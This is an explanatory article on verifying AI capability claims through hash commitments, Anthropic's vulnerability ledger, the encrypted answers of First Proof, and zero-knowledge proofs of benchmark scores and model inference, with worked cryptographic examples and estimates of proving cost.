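That creation time also exposes a weakness in the ledger's dates. The Botan entry has a commitment date of 28 March, but nobody could have computed the hash in March if the file contains a time from May. By 14 May, Botan's maintainers had released a fix and the flaw had been public for five weeks, so the hash is no evidence that Anthropic knew about it early. Anthropic's record of a reply from the maintainers on 27 March is better evidence, because they could contradict it if it were false. Anthropic discloses that its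 commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the hashes. An independent timestamp would have established when the commitment was made.

**The wolfSSL signature flaw.** A function in wolfSSL, another cryptography library, accepted a signature made of two zeros as valid for any message. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* explains the flaw at length, but the hash does not cover that explanation. In the hashed file, the fields for the description, location, technical details and reproduction steps are blank. The file contains only the project, the type of flaw, two severity ratings, some record-keeping data and the title "eccsi universal signature forgery via r 0 s 0 missing s".

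This title is fairly specific to an expert, since r and s are the two parts of the signature and the title gives the values that break the check. Anthropic could not have attached the title to an unrelated flaw later, but it could have written any explanation it liked after the maintainers fixed the problem. This is like committing to the names of the 200 benchmark tasks but not their contents.

A flaw in wolfSSL let an attacker forge a certificate for any website, and wolfSSL's maintainers rated it critical. In May, Anthropic used it as an example of what Mythos Preview could do and promised a full technical analysis within weeks. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* has included a report since 2 June, but readers cannot check the commitment because the company is withholding the hashed file, which mentions other findings that are still secret. Anthropic could have avoided this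 by keeping references to other findings out of the file, or by hashing each field separately in a Merkle tree and revealing only those that were safe to publish.

All three flaws were real, because the maintainers fixed them. This supports Anthropic's claims, but the evidence comes from the fixes rather than the hashes. Another of the April hashes may correspond to a publicly disclosed flaw. Carlini and colleagues described a flaw in virtual-machine software that let a guest system write into the host's memory. NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), published on the same day, describes a flaw of this kind in Amazon's Firecracker. The resemblance suggests that they may be the same flaw, but a reader would need the April document to check.

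The ledger does better on the problem of one hash among many. Anthropic says it never removes a hash, so it can't quietly drop findings that turn out badly. Instead, it marks them as withdrawn or duplicate. In November, three of its published totals fell because it had found many duplicates among its own reports, and it explained the change. However, if Anthropic withdraws a finding before opening it, readers see only the hash and a date, so they can't tell what was wrong with it. Anthropic also runs the ledger itself, so outsiders can check that it never removes a hash only if they keep their own copies.

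### What the critics wanted to see

The hashes did not satisfy everyone. In the blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, flyingpenguin complained that only seven of the 244 pages in the model's system card supported the claim that the model was too dangerous to release. Those pages had no catalogue numbers for flaws, no standard severity scores, and no baseline.

Anthropic argues that it could show little else without putting people at risk. Its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, governs when it may publish. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the restrictions made some claims hard to verify, and offered the hashes for that reason. Risk is a good reason to withhold the details of unfixed flaws, but a weaker reason to withhold totals and comparisons, which would give an attacker almost nothing.

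Anthropic has since published many of those totals. By 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed, including some that other people had already reported. Anthropic gives both the model's and the firm's severity ratings for 1,868 findings. The two ratings match exactly for 88% of these, close to the 89% Anthropic reported in April from a sample about a tenth the size.

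In that group, the firms rated 189 flaws critical and 1,222 high. With so many candidates still pending, a claim of thousands of serious flaws looks plausible. April's more specific projection, of over a thousand more critical flaws, is still unproven. The firms work for Anthropic, which publishes the figures, so outsiders still have to trust both. But the figures are much better evidence of the size of the discovery than the 15 hashes could be.

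Progress is slow because people have to review, report and fix each flaw. VulnCheck, a security company, put the backlog at more than 21,000 when Anthropic's list had 23,019 candidates. A promise to open every commitment by a deadline is much easier to keep for 15 documents than for several thousand.

### First Proof and its encrypted answers

The mathematicians had an easier job because they controlled both the secret and its release date. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research on 5 February and invited everyone to try them on AI systems. One is, roughly, whether every network contains a fairly large group of points with only weak connections between them. Each question's author had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk.

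The group posted the proofs in encrypted form and released them on 13 February. Until then, an AI system could search the whole web, which the group wanted because working mathematicians do the same. The questions were public from the start, so anyone could judge whether they were interesting or fair, but nobody could use them as a secret test later.

The group had tried about 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI before choosing the ten. One condition for choosing a question was that the AI had not found an existing answer that the authors didn't know about. The group switched off data sharing, but by its reading of the companies' terms, Google still kept the text for three days and OpenAI for 30. Two of the developers whose models people were going to test therefore already had the questions, but not the answers, on their servers. The encrypted files also contain no information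 about the questions that the group tried and left out.

### Why encryption isn't automatically a commitment

Encryption is designed to hide a text from people without the key, but not always to tie the key holder to a single text. The clearest example is the *one-time pad*, a cipher that uses a random key as long as the message.

Suppose that a mathematician has decided whether a conjecture holds or fails, and publishes the encrypted answer KWZRB. To decrypt it, a reader moves each letter back through the alphabet by the position of the matching letter in the key, counting A as 0, B as 1 and so on:

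| Published text | Key released later | Decrypted answer |
|---|---|---|
| KWZRB | DIOOJ | HOLDS |
| KWZRB | FWRGJ | FAILS |

Both keys look equally random, so the mathematician can wait to see what everyone else finds and then release whichever key gives the right answer. Because a suitable key exists for every five-letter word, the published text hides the answer perfectly but does not commit the mathematician to any answer.

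Most modern ciphers use a short key for a long file, which gives a cheat much less freedom because almost every wrong key produces gibberish. But with AES-GCM, one of the most widely used encryption methods on the internet, a cheat can still construct a single encrypted file that opens to two different texts under two different keys. Both texts pass the built-in check for tampering. As with the twelve election PDFs, the cheat has to construct the file before publishing it.

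The mathematicians could make the encrypted file binding by publishing a salted hash of the answers alongside it, or a hash of the key. A random 256-bit key can't feasibly be guessed, so its hash needs no salt, and once the key is fixed, the file can decrypt to only one set of answers. Abouzaid and colleagues don't name their cipher or mention an accompanying hash, so their paper doesn't establish that the files were binding.

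Encryption has a practical advantage over a hash because the published file contains the whole answer. Its owner can't lose the document and only has to release a short key to reveal it. But anyone who steals the key or breaks the cipher can read everything. A salted hash contains no text to recover, so it is safer for tasks that a developer wants to keep secret for years.

The lack of a guarantee probably mattered little for First Proof. A proof's validity doesn't depend on when it was written, and the group mainly wanted to keep the answers from AI systems for a week. Binding would have mattered if one of the group's answers had been wrong. Several questions ask for a yes or a no, and if an AI system had proved the opposite answer during that week, a flexible cipher would have let the author switch to it unnoticed.

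### Scores without a common test

In the group's trials, the best public models had one attempt at each question and struggled with many. Developers did better with systems they ran themselves. OpenAI initially thought that six of its model's ten answers were probably correct, but withdrew one after the official solutions and comments appeared. Google DeepMind reported six correct answers for its research agent Aletheia, based on the majority view of the experts who read them, though the experts disagreed about one. These scores date from February 2026, and AI systems have since become much better at mathematics. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

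The encrypted answers could not resolve the disagreements over these scores. A question can have several correct proofs, so experts couldn't just compare an attempt with the official proof. They had to read each argument and decide whether its gaps were serious, and First Proof had no formal grading scheme. The conditions also varied. OpenAI said its staff had chosen the best of several attempts on some questions and had asked the model to expand some of its proofs. Answering alone on the first attempt is harder, even if the final scores are the same.

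For a second set of questions, Abouzaid and colleagues were open to agreements for testing AI models before making the questions public. They could then set the same conditions for every model, and developers would not have a week to retry and edit. But the group would have to send the questions to the developers' models while they were still secret, which is the usual difficulty with evaluator-held tasks. The group also hoped to learn from the first round how to grade answers, and to turn the experiment into a more formal benchmark.

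### What outsiders could check for themselves

A mathematician can check a First Proof solution by reading it, without trusting the person who wrote it. A security researcher can check the Botan file almost as independently by building the library and running the attack. In both cases, the opened document is itself the evidence, and the commitment adds only a date and a guarantee that the document hasn't changed since.

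Outsiders still have to trust the people involved about how the documents were produced. The Botan file includes a message to the maintainers in which an Anthropic researcher writes that a language model found the flaw and that he checked it himself. Readers can't confirm from the code that the model found it, or tell how much help it had. With First Proof, readers rely on the mathematicians' word that the answers had never been public. There is good reason to believe them, since the group took no money for the project and none of its members worked for an AI company during it, but readers can't verify the claim from the files.

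A developer's 200 tasks would be less informative than either. If the developer opened its commitment and every hash matched, outsiders could read the tasks, judge their difficulty and try them on other models. But the tasks contain no record of the model's performance, so outsiders would still have only the developer's word that the model solved 124 of them.

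## How can a proof show a hidden model's score?

The developer can run the benchmark as usual and then compute a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model earned at least the claimed 124 passes on the committed tasks. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this "verifiable testing" and distinguishes it from proofs about how a developer trained a model and proofs about a single answer.

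### The claim, stated exactly

The simplest version has a hidden model and public tasks. The developer publishes a commitment c to the model's weights. It then claims to know weights W and a salt r such that Commit(W; r) = c and the model with weights W gets at least s of the n tasks right. To hide the tasks too, it commits to them and adds a line to the claim:

```
Public   c_W, c_T     commitments to the weights and to the tasks
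         n, s         200 and 124
         Run, Grade   the programs that produce and mark an answer

Secret   W, r_W       the weights and their salt
         T, r_T       the tasks t_1 ... t_n and their salts

Claim    Commit(W; r_W) = c_W
         Commit(T; r_T) = c_T
         Grade(t_1, Run(W, t_1)) + ... + Grade(t_n, Run(W, t_n)) >= s
```

Run covers the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), the scaffold, and the seed for any random choices the model makes as it writes. Grade applies the checks in a task's files and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The value c_T can be the Merkle root that the developer timestamped before the test. Cryptographers call the secret inputs the *witness*. The witness includes the model's answers, so they stay secret too.

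The salt on the weights stops a reader from hashing an open model's published weights to check whether the developer's "new" model is the same one. This protection may benefit some developers more than their customers.

The proof must show that the prover knows suitable weights W, not just that such weights exist. For a large share of all possible weights, some salt exists that would produce c, although nobody could find it, so a proof of existence alone would establish almost nothing. Cryptographers say that a prover knows W if a procedure that could rerun the prover's software at will, with different challenges each time, could recover W from its responses.

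An "at least" claim works for a product launch page. But a developer that prefers a low score could truthfully prove "at least 100" for a model that passed 124, so a claim used in a safety decision should state the exact number.

*TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarks, describes a further problem with hidden tasks. The owner of a benchmark could show an auditor a good set of tasks and then test models on a poor one. To prevent this, the owner can give the auditor the commitment and later prove that the test used the committed set. In the example, an auditor could read the 200 tasks in confidence and confirm that they match c_T. Everyone else would then know that the proof is about the tasks the auditor read.

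A zero-knowledge proof hides secrets from the verifier but not from the prover, who needs all of them to compute the proof. If the developer holds the benchmark tasks, it can compute the proof because it also has the model's weights. If an evaluator holds the tasks, neither side can compute the proof alone unless the other reveals its secret.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Peng and colleagues describe a typical proof system as three programs. KeyGen takes the computation to be proved and produces two public keys, one for proving and one for checking. Prove takes the proving key, the public values and the witness, and produces the proof. Verify takes the checking key, the public values and the proof, and outputs yes or no. It never receives the witness, and it usually runs far faster than Prove.

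A useful system has three properties:

- **Completeness.** If the claim is true and the developer follows the rules, Verify accepts.
- **Soundness.** If the model passed only 110 tasks, the developer cannot produce a proof of 124 that Verify accepts, except with negligible probability.
- **Zero knowledge.** The proof reveals nothing about the witness beyond the truth of the claim.

Readers of the claim learn the score, the number of tasks, and usually the model's general architecture, because they have to know which computation the proof is about. Soundness covers only the claim as written, so a mistake in Run or Grade can lead to a valid proof of a meaningless score.

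### Turning a network into equations

A neural network consists of layers. A typical layer multiplies its incoming numbers by a grid of weights, called a matrix, and passes the results through a non-linear function. A common one is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero.

Most proof systems work in a *finite field*, the set of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Arithmetic in the field wraps around like the hours on a clock, so if p is 101, then 60 + 50 = 9. Real systems use far larger primes. Field arithmetic is exact, and two different polynomials can agree at only a few points, which makes errors easy to catch.

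But models calculate with fractions, so the developer has to round those fractions to whole numbers. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) describes the basic method. For 8-bit numbers, the software divides the largest value in a matrix by 127 to get a step size, then stores each value as a whole number of steps. If the largest weight is 1.27, the step is 0.01 and a weight of 0.734 becomes 73.

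Multiplying two rounded numbers also multiplies their units. If 73 and 52 both count hundredths, their product, 3,796, counts ten-thousandths. The prover has to scale it back to hundredths before the numbers grow large enough to wrap around. A field has no built-in way to round, so the prover supplies the result and the remainder, and proves that 3,796 = 37 × 100 + 96. It must also prove that the remainder is between 0 and 99. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could write 36 × 100 + 196 and pass the check with the wrong result, 36.

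For non-linear steps, the system uses a *lookup table*, a fixed list of every allowed input with its correct output. The prover shows that each input-output pair from these steps appears in the table, without revealing which pair it used. A table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 entries.

The proof also has to link the equations together. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) lists three conditions for every matrix multiplication in a network: the input is the output of the previous step, the multiplication is correct, and the weights match the published hash. Without the last condition, the developer could run a different model and still produce a valid proof.

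Rounding avoids the need to imitate ordinary fractional arithmetic inside a proof, which Yoon and colleagues found could make proving more than 1,200 times slower. But the rounded model is slightly different and may get a different score. In their tests on nine language models, quality depended more on the precision of the numbers passing between layers than on the precision of the weights. In several of the larger models, much of the loss in quality came from a single table, for the inverse square root that keeps those numbers in a sensible range. Making only that table more precise brought quality almost back to normal.

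A proved score of 62% therefore belongs to the rounded model. If the developer sells the original model, it should report both models' scores. A large difference between them would make the proof much less useful.

### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the work in a language model. The textbook method for multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications, and a proof with an equation for each of them would be huge. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a product without recomputing it. Here A holds a layer's weights, B holds its inputs, C is the claimed product and r is a vector that the verifier picks at random:

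```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |    r = | 10 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  50 |        |  3 |
```

The verifier tests whether A(Br) = Cr, working in the field with p = 101:

1. Br is (5 × 10 + 6 × 3, 7 × 10 + 8 × 3), or (68, 94).
2. A(Br) is (68 + 2 × 94, 3 × 68 + 4 × 94), or (256, 580), which wraps around to (54, 75).
3. Cr is (19 × 10 + 22 × 3, 43 × 10 + 50 × 3), which is also (256, 580), or (54, 75).

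The two sides match, so the verifier accepts C. If the prover had put 51 in the bottom right corner instead of 50, the second entry of Cr would have been 583, which wraps around to 78, and the check would have failed.

A wrong C can pass only by chance. Here the error adds 1 × 3 to the second entry, and the verifier would have missed it only if the second number in r had been 0, which has a probability of 1/101. More generally, let D = C − AB, and suppose that D has a nonzero entry in column j of some row. Once the verifier has chosen every number in r except the jth, exactly one value of the jth number makes that row of Dr zero, so a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. With a 31-bit prime, that is about one in two billion, and a second independent check makes it about one in four billion billion.

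*VeriML* (2019) used this test to shrink its proofs about neural networks. For n × n matrices, the test needs three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, or 3n² ordinary multiplications. When n is 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications, instead of the 69 billion needed to multiply the matrices directly.

The verifier has to choose r after the prover has fixed C. A prover that knew r would be (10, 3) could add 3 to the 43 and subtract 10 from the 50. The bottom row would then be (46, 40), which is wrong in both places, but 46 × 10 + 40 × 3 is still 580. Cryptographers use the same trick to define zero knowledge precisely. If someone who picks the challenges in advance can convincingly imitate the whole exchange without knowing the secrets, the exchange can't reveal them.

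### From the matrix check to sumcheck

To compute A(Br), the verifier needs A, which holds the weights. The verifier can have A if the weights are public. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) uses a refined version of the check to let a laptop verify the work of a remote server that runs an open model. For a hidden model, the prover has to convince the verifier that A(Br) is right without showing A. VeriML does this by putting the matrix check inside a zero-knowledge proof. Many newer systems use the *sumcheck protocol*, which extends the idea of testing at random points.

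The second entry of A(Br) is 3 × 68 + 4 × 94, which equals 75 in the field. The prover wants to show this without listing the terms. It represents the two weights by the line 3 + x, which equals 3 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1. In the same way, it represents 68 and 94 by the line 68 + 26x. The prover multiplies the two lines in the field to get 2 + 45x + 26x² and sends this polynomial to the verifier.

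The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 73, add up to the claimed sum of 75. It then picks a random point, say x = 5, where the polynomial equals 69. The prover now only has to show that the two lines' values at x = 5 multiply to 69. The first line gives 8 and the second gives 97, and 8 × 97 equals 69 in the field.

A prover that claimed 78 instead of 75 would have to send a different polynomial, since the correct one adds up to 75. Two different polynomials with no power higher than x² agree at no more than two points, so checking one point chosen at random from 101 would expose the false claim at least 99 times out of 101.

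Longer sums work the same way. The prover pairs up the terms and draws a line through each pair, and evaluating each line at the verifier's random point halves the number of terms. A sum of 4,096 terms shrinks to one in 12 rounds. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025) treats the rows and columns of C as positions on a polynomial and tests it at one random position, so a single sum covers the entire product instead of a separate sum for every entry.

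At the end, the verifier needs one value derived from the weights and one from the layer's inputs. For the weights, the developer uses a *polynomial commitment*, which they can open at any point on the polynomial, including points between the original numbers, without revealing the rest. The layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the value derived from them becomes a claim about that earlier layer. The prover works backwards through the layers until it reaches the task itself. *SafetyNets* (2017) was an early use of this method for neural networks, but its verifier had the weights and checked them directly.

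Sumcheck alone isn't zero-knowledge. The numbers 2, 45 and 26 depend on the weights, and enough such messages could reveal the weights. To keep them secret, a system has to mask the numbers with random ones. *Sable* (2026), a sumcheck system for language models, leaves this masking to future work, so it can prove that a computation was correct but doesn't guarantee that the weights stay hidden.

So far, the verifier has chosen random points during a conversation with the prover, but a published score needs a proof that anyone can check at any time. The usual solution, the *Fiat–Shamir* method, computes each challenge by hashing everything the prover has sent so far. The prover can't know the challenge before fixing its message, because any change to the message changes the hash. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri,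 2025) notes that the security argument usually treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real function is.

Hashing also gives a cheat unlimited private attempts. It can alter a wrong C slightly, compute the new challenge, and repeat until the challenge fails to reveal the error. With 101 possible challenges, that would take around a hundred tries. Designers therefore allow so many possible challenges, or repeat the check so many times, that even years of trying would almost certainly fail.

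### The first general demonstration on benchmarks

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, February 2024) combined these techniques for benchmark results. A zk-SNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the verifier can check without any back-and-forth with the prover. Earlier work had proved the accuracy of particular kinds of network, such as convolutional networks for images, or had mentioned benchmark scores as a possible use. The paper gave the first end-to-end demonstration that covered many kinds of model.

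They used EZKL, an open-source toolkit whose developers were among the paper's authors. The process has four steps:

1. The developer saves the model in ONNX, a common file format for models. EZKL converts its operations into equations and produces a proving key and a checking key.
2. The developer runs the model on the test data in the normal way, which is cheap.
3. EZKL rounds each input and output and generates a proof for each pair. The proof includes a hash of the weights, written H(W), so a reader can see that every answer came from the same model.
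4. The developer joins the proofs into one *attestation*, a package that supports the overall score. (Hardware makers use the same word for a signed statement about a secure enclave, which is a different thing.)

The developer runs the model before proving anything, so the developer can first check whether rounding has lowered the score. South and colleagues say that rounding can change an output by a few percent when the developer gives up accuracy for speed.

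They measured the resources needed to produce one proof for each of eight models, using CPUs without GPUs. For the two language models, one proof covers one token.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 13 KB |
| Support vector machine | 30 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 23 KB |
| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 s | 0.02 s | 26 KB |
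| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 21 KB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 KB |
| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 KB |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB |
| nanoGPT, a small transformer | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB |

The proofs are small and quick to check, as a public attestation requires, but proving time rises steeply with model size. Proving took 46 minutes per token for the nanoGPT model, which was tiny even by 2024 standards, and the proving key filled 219 GB. At that speed, 200 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take more than six days on one machine.

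Part of the reason is that, as South and colleagues describe it, EZKL verifies a dot product by keeping a running total with an equation for every step, so the proof grows with the number of operations. They call the growth in proving time roughly linear, but their table shows a steeper increase at the top end, where nanoGPT has about five times as many equations as the image generator and took twenty times as long.

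### Joining the proofs into one score

South and colleagues describe three ways to join the proofs, which differ mainly in what they reveal.

The developer can bundle all the proofs with the model's outputs so that readers can calculate the score themselves. This takes almost no extra work. It also lets readers investigate questions the developer didn't plan for, such as whether a face-recognition model with high overall accuracy does worse on some groups of people. However, competitors could use the outputs to train a copy of the model.

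Alternatively, the developer can generate one more proof that shows all the individual proofs are valid and gathers their outputs. This still reveals the outputs and takes more computation, so it mostly makes sense on a blockchain, where one proof is more convenient than thousands.

For a private benchmark, the developer would choose a custom joining proof that verifies all the individual proofs, compares the hidden outputs with the correct answers, and reveals only the score. Somebody has to inspect the code that calculates the score, and each new kind of test needs its own version.

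That last requirement is hard to meet for engineering tasks. South and colleagues ran nanoGPT on a sample of HumanEval, a set of programming problems whose grader runs the model's code. With a simple bundle, readers can see the code and run it themselves. To keep the code secret, the developer would also have to prove that it put the tokens in the right order, ran the resulting program correctly and got the stated result. South and colleagues call this much harder and did not demonstrate it. A zkVM, which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly, could in principle prove the grading, but testing a repaired training script may take hours of computing.

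They also discuss hiding the questions, which technically only requires making the inputs private in the joining proof. They point out that a score on an unknown test carries no information by itself. It becomes useful when a developer proves several models' scores against the same dataset hash, because readers can then see progress without seeing the test. The developer could also prove separate facts about the hidden dataset.

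The weights hash can link a score to later use of the model. If a customer doubts that an answer came from the tested model, they can challenge the company to prove that the model with the same H(W) gives that answer. The company computes a proof only when challenged, so customers get their answers immediately. A successful response shows that the company has a model that could have produced the answer, but not that it used that model at the time.

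EZKL's proofs depend on public parameters generated from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. The parameters therefore come from a ceremony with many contributors, which is safe as long as at least one of them destroyed their share. The commitments also rely on elliptic-curve pairings, and pairing-based signatures are on the government list that Valsorda read as a warning. An attacker who broke the underlying curves could work out the secret numbers from the public parameters, even if every contributor had destroyed their share.

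### What has followed

Later systems are much faster. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved a computation by GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, although GPT-2 has about 500 times as many parameters as the nanoGPT model that took 46 minutes. The comparison is rough because the hardware differed and, as *Sable* points out, *zkGPT* doesn't state the number of tokens.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. That is still high for long tasks, but FlashProve works on large models of a modern design.

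Most of this research is about single answers, and Scaramuzza and colleagues found the same emphasis on inference in their 2025 survey of the field. To prove the 62%, a developer would have to add the joining and grading steps that South and colleagues described.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer to proving a test result. An auditor receives a proof about a committed model and accepts or rejects a claimed outcome of its training, without learning the weights or the training data. To keep the proof practical, the system measures the outcome with a formula like the *loss* used in training, which for a language model usually measures how badly it predicts a given text. This avoids the need for long answers or a complicated grader. But a model that predicts text about training scripts very well may still fail to repair one.

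### P4Bench leaves the model out

Proving that a model's computation was done correctly takes a lot of computation because the model is large. In *P4Bench*, presented at a mathematics workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues avoid this by proving only that an answer is correct. They publish the problems and keep the answers private. A company runs its model however it likes and submits a zero-knowledge proof that it has a right answer. Anyone can check the proof without learning the answer, which could otherwise end up in training data.

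The approach needs problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, and Zhao and colleagues use two kinds. In a *satisfiability* problem, the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds. A small example has three conditions: a or b is true, a is false or c is true, and b and c are not both true. One solution is a and c true, b false. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the conditions become three equations:

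```
(1 - a)(1 - b) = 0        a(1 - c) = 0        bc = 0
```

The proof shows that the company knows values that satisfy these equations and that each value is 0 or 1. Real problems have many more variables, but the equations stay simple.

In a *discrete logarithm* problem, the model has to find an exponent in a finite field. For example, if the field is the integers modulo 17, the power of 3 that equals 13 is 3⁴, because 81 is 13 more than a multiple of 17. With a carefully chosen large prime in place of 17, finding the exponent becomes very hard, but checking it takes relatively few multiplications.

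Zhao and colleagues tested frontier language models on both kinds of problem. They report that the benchmark can distinguish the models' abilities and that generating and checking the proofs is practical. The computation required depends on the problem, not the model, so a company could prove an answer from its largest model with no more computation than one from its smallest.

But such a proof shows only that someone has a right answer. It would still be valid if a company solved the satisfiability problems with an ordinary solver program, asked a mathematician, ran a stronger model than the one it names, or let the named model try a thousand times. The claim stated at the start of this section includes the weights and the program that ran them, so it rules out a human or a different program, provided that Run itself doesn't contain a solver.

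A proof that an answer is correct doesn't show which model produced it, or whether a model produced it. This doesn't matter if the question is whether anyone can solve a famous problem, since a correct answer settles that, and a proof can show the answer is correct while keeping it secret. But a benchmark score is a claim about a particular model. The developer's 200 tasks came from work its engineers had already finished, so the company has a working solution to every one. With proofs of correct answers alone, it could truthfully prove 200 out of 200 without running the model.

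## Can frontier models and long agent tasks be proved?

Proving the 62% takes a lot of computation because the proof has to include the model. In early 2024, South and colleagues needed 46 minutes per token for a tiny transformer. The fastest provers of late 2026 take one or two hundredths of a second per token on models thousands of times larger, which is fast enough for a benchmark of short questions. Agent tasks, in which a model works for hours with tools, are much harder to prove, partly because long texts require more computation per token and partly because so much of the work happens outside the model.

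### What the fastest provers achieve

The published figures come from different kinds of sources. zkLLM and zkGPT appeared at peer-reviewed security conferences. The zkPyTorch figure comes from its maker, Polyhedra, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the paper that reports the same figure describes no experimental setup. The figures for zkLLM, zkGPT and Anthropic's FlashProve come from *Sable*, which collected them for comparison with its own.

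| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | one A100 GPU | 0.39 s | peer-reviewed, 2024 |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 0.1 billion | 16 CPU cores | 21.8 s for the whole text | peer-reviewed, 2025 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 0.1 billion | 32 CPU threads | 6.5 s | test by Yoon and colleagues, 2026 |
| zkPyTorch | Llama 3, 8 billion | one CPU core | 150 s | vendor |
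| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | one H100 GPU | 0.009 s | developer's report, 2026 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 0.015 to 0.024 s | author's paper, 2026 |

Llama 4 Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, a model with many parts, only a few of which process each token. Each token uses about 16 billion of the model's 401 billion parameters, so proving its computation takes less work than if every token used all of them.

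Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak (2026) warn in *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems* that published comparisons of provers often mix different workloads, hardware and types of proof. The table also mixes them. *Sable* is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, but it ran on a GPU with 3.5 times as many cores, and its proofs don't hide the weights, whereas those of zkLLM and FlashProve do.

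Proof sizes vary even more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, a 2026 paper discussed below, measured a 183-kilobyte zkLLM proof for a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 2.4 seconds to check. FlashProve's proofs are about 19 megabytes per request. Sable's are 135 to 346 megabytes, and each takes 19 to 40 seconds to check on one processor core.

These rates are possible because the prover starts with a finished text. A model writes one token at a time, but the prover can process every position in a single pass. The proof then shows that each token is the one the model would have chosen after the tokens before it.

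### The bill for 200 million tokens

If each of the developer's 200 tasks takes a million tokens, including the files and tool results that the model reads, the total is 200 million tokens. At one second per token, one machine would need about 6.3 years to prove them all. A hundred machines working on different tasks at the same time would need 23 days.

FlashProve processes about 111 tokens a second, which cuts the total to 21 days on one GPU. But it works on windows of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only the token that follows the window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser standard than whether each token was the model's first choice. Applying the default check to all 200 million tokens would require a separate window for each and take one GPU about 59 years.

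*Sable* checks every token the model writes. With each proof covering 16,384 tokens, it would finish in 56 days on one GPU. That would cost about $3,400 at the paper's quoted rental price of $2.50 an hour, so cost is no longer much of an obstacle for a 32-billion-parameter model working on short texts. The developer would publish about 12,000 proofs totalling 4.4 terabytes, and a reader with one processor core could check them all in under six days.

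Each Sable proof would also reveal part of the developer's model, because it shows the verifier small random pieces of the encoded weights. After about 19,000 proofs, a reader could calculate all the weights, and this benchmark would need almost 49,000 proofs at 4,096 tokens each. The Sable paper therefore recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

### Larger models and longer texts

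Kimi K2, a large open model, has roughly a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. If FlashProve's cost per active parameter stayed the same, proving 200 million tokens from such a model would take one H100 about 41 days. The assumption is optimistic. On a smaller mixture of experts, Sable needed 6 to 11 times as long per active parameter as FlashProve did, partly because attention and the commitment to the full set of weights don't shrink when each token uses fewer experts. (*Attention* is the step in which a model compares each token with all the earlier ones.)

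*zkLLMPoT* reports a more encouraging result, with a model that had 104 times as many parameters taking only 8.3 times as long to prove. But the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. In the models with just over a billion parameters, one part of attention took more than half the proving time, and that part depends on the length of the text and the number of attention units, not directly on the parameter count. At frontier size, the weights would probably account for more of the proving time, which would then grow faster with parameter count.

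Memory is also a problem because the intermediate numbers for one long text take up terabytes. Sable recomputes them layer by layer to avoid storing them. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* divides each large operation into rows and segments, proves them separately and merges the proofs. The paper states that this framework can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

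Long texts are a bigger worry than large models. At 16,384 tokens, attention takes 12 milliseconds per token, about half of Sable's proving time, and its time per token grows in proportion to the length of the text. A million-token text is 61 times longer, so attention alone would take about 0.73 seconds per token. The benchmark would then take about 4.7 years on one GPU and cost about $100,000, close to the estimate at one second per token. But the proof wouldn't run on that GPU, which ran out of memory at 32,000 tokens.

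The developer could keep the texts short by having the scaffold summarise the work and restart the model about every 16,000 tokens. That would bring the total back to about 56 days, but it might lower the score, and the developer would be choosing a scaffold to suit the prover.

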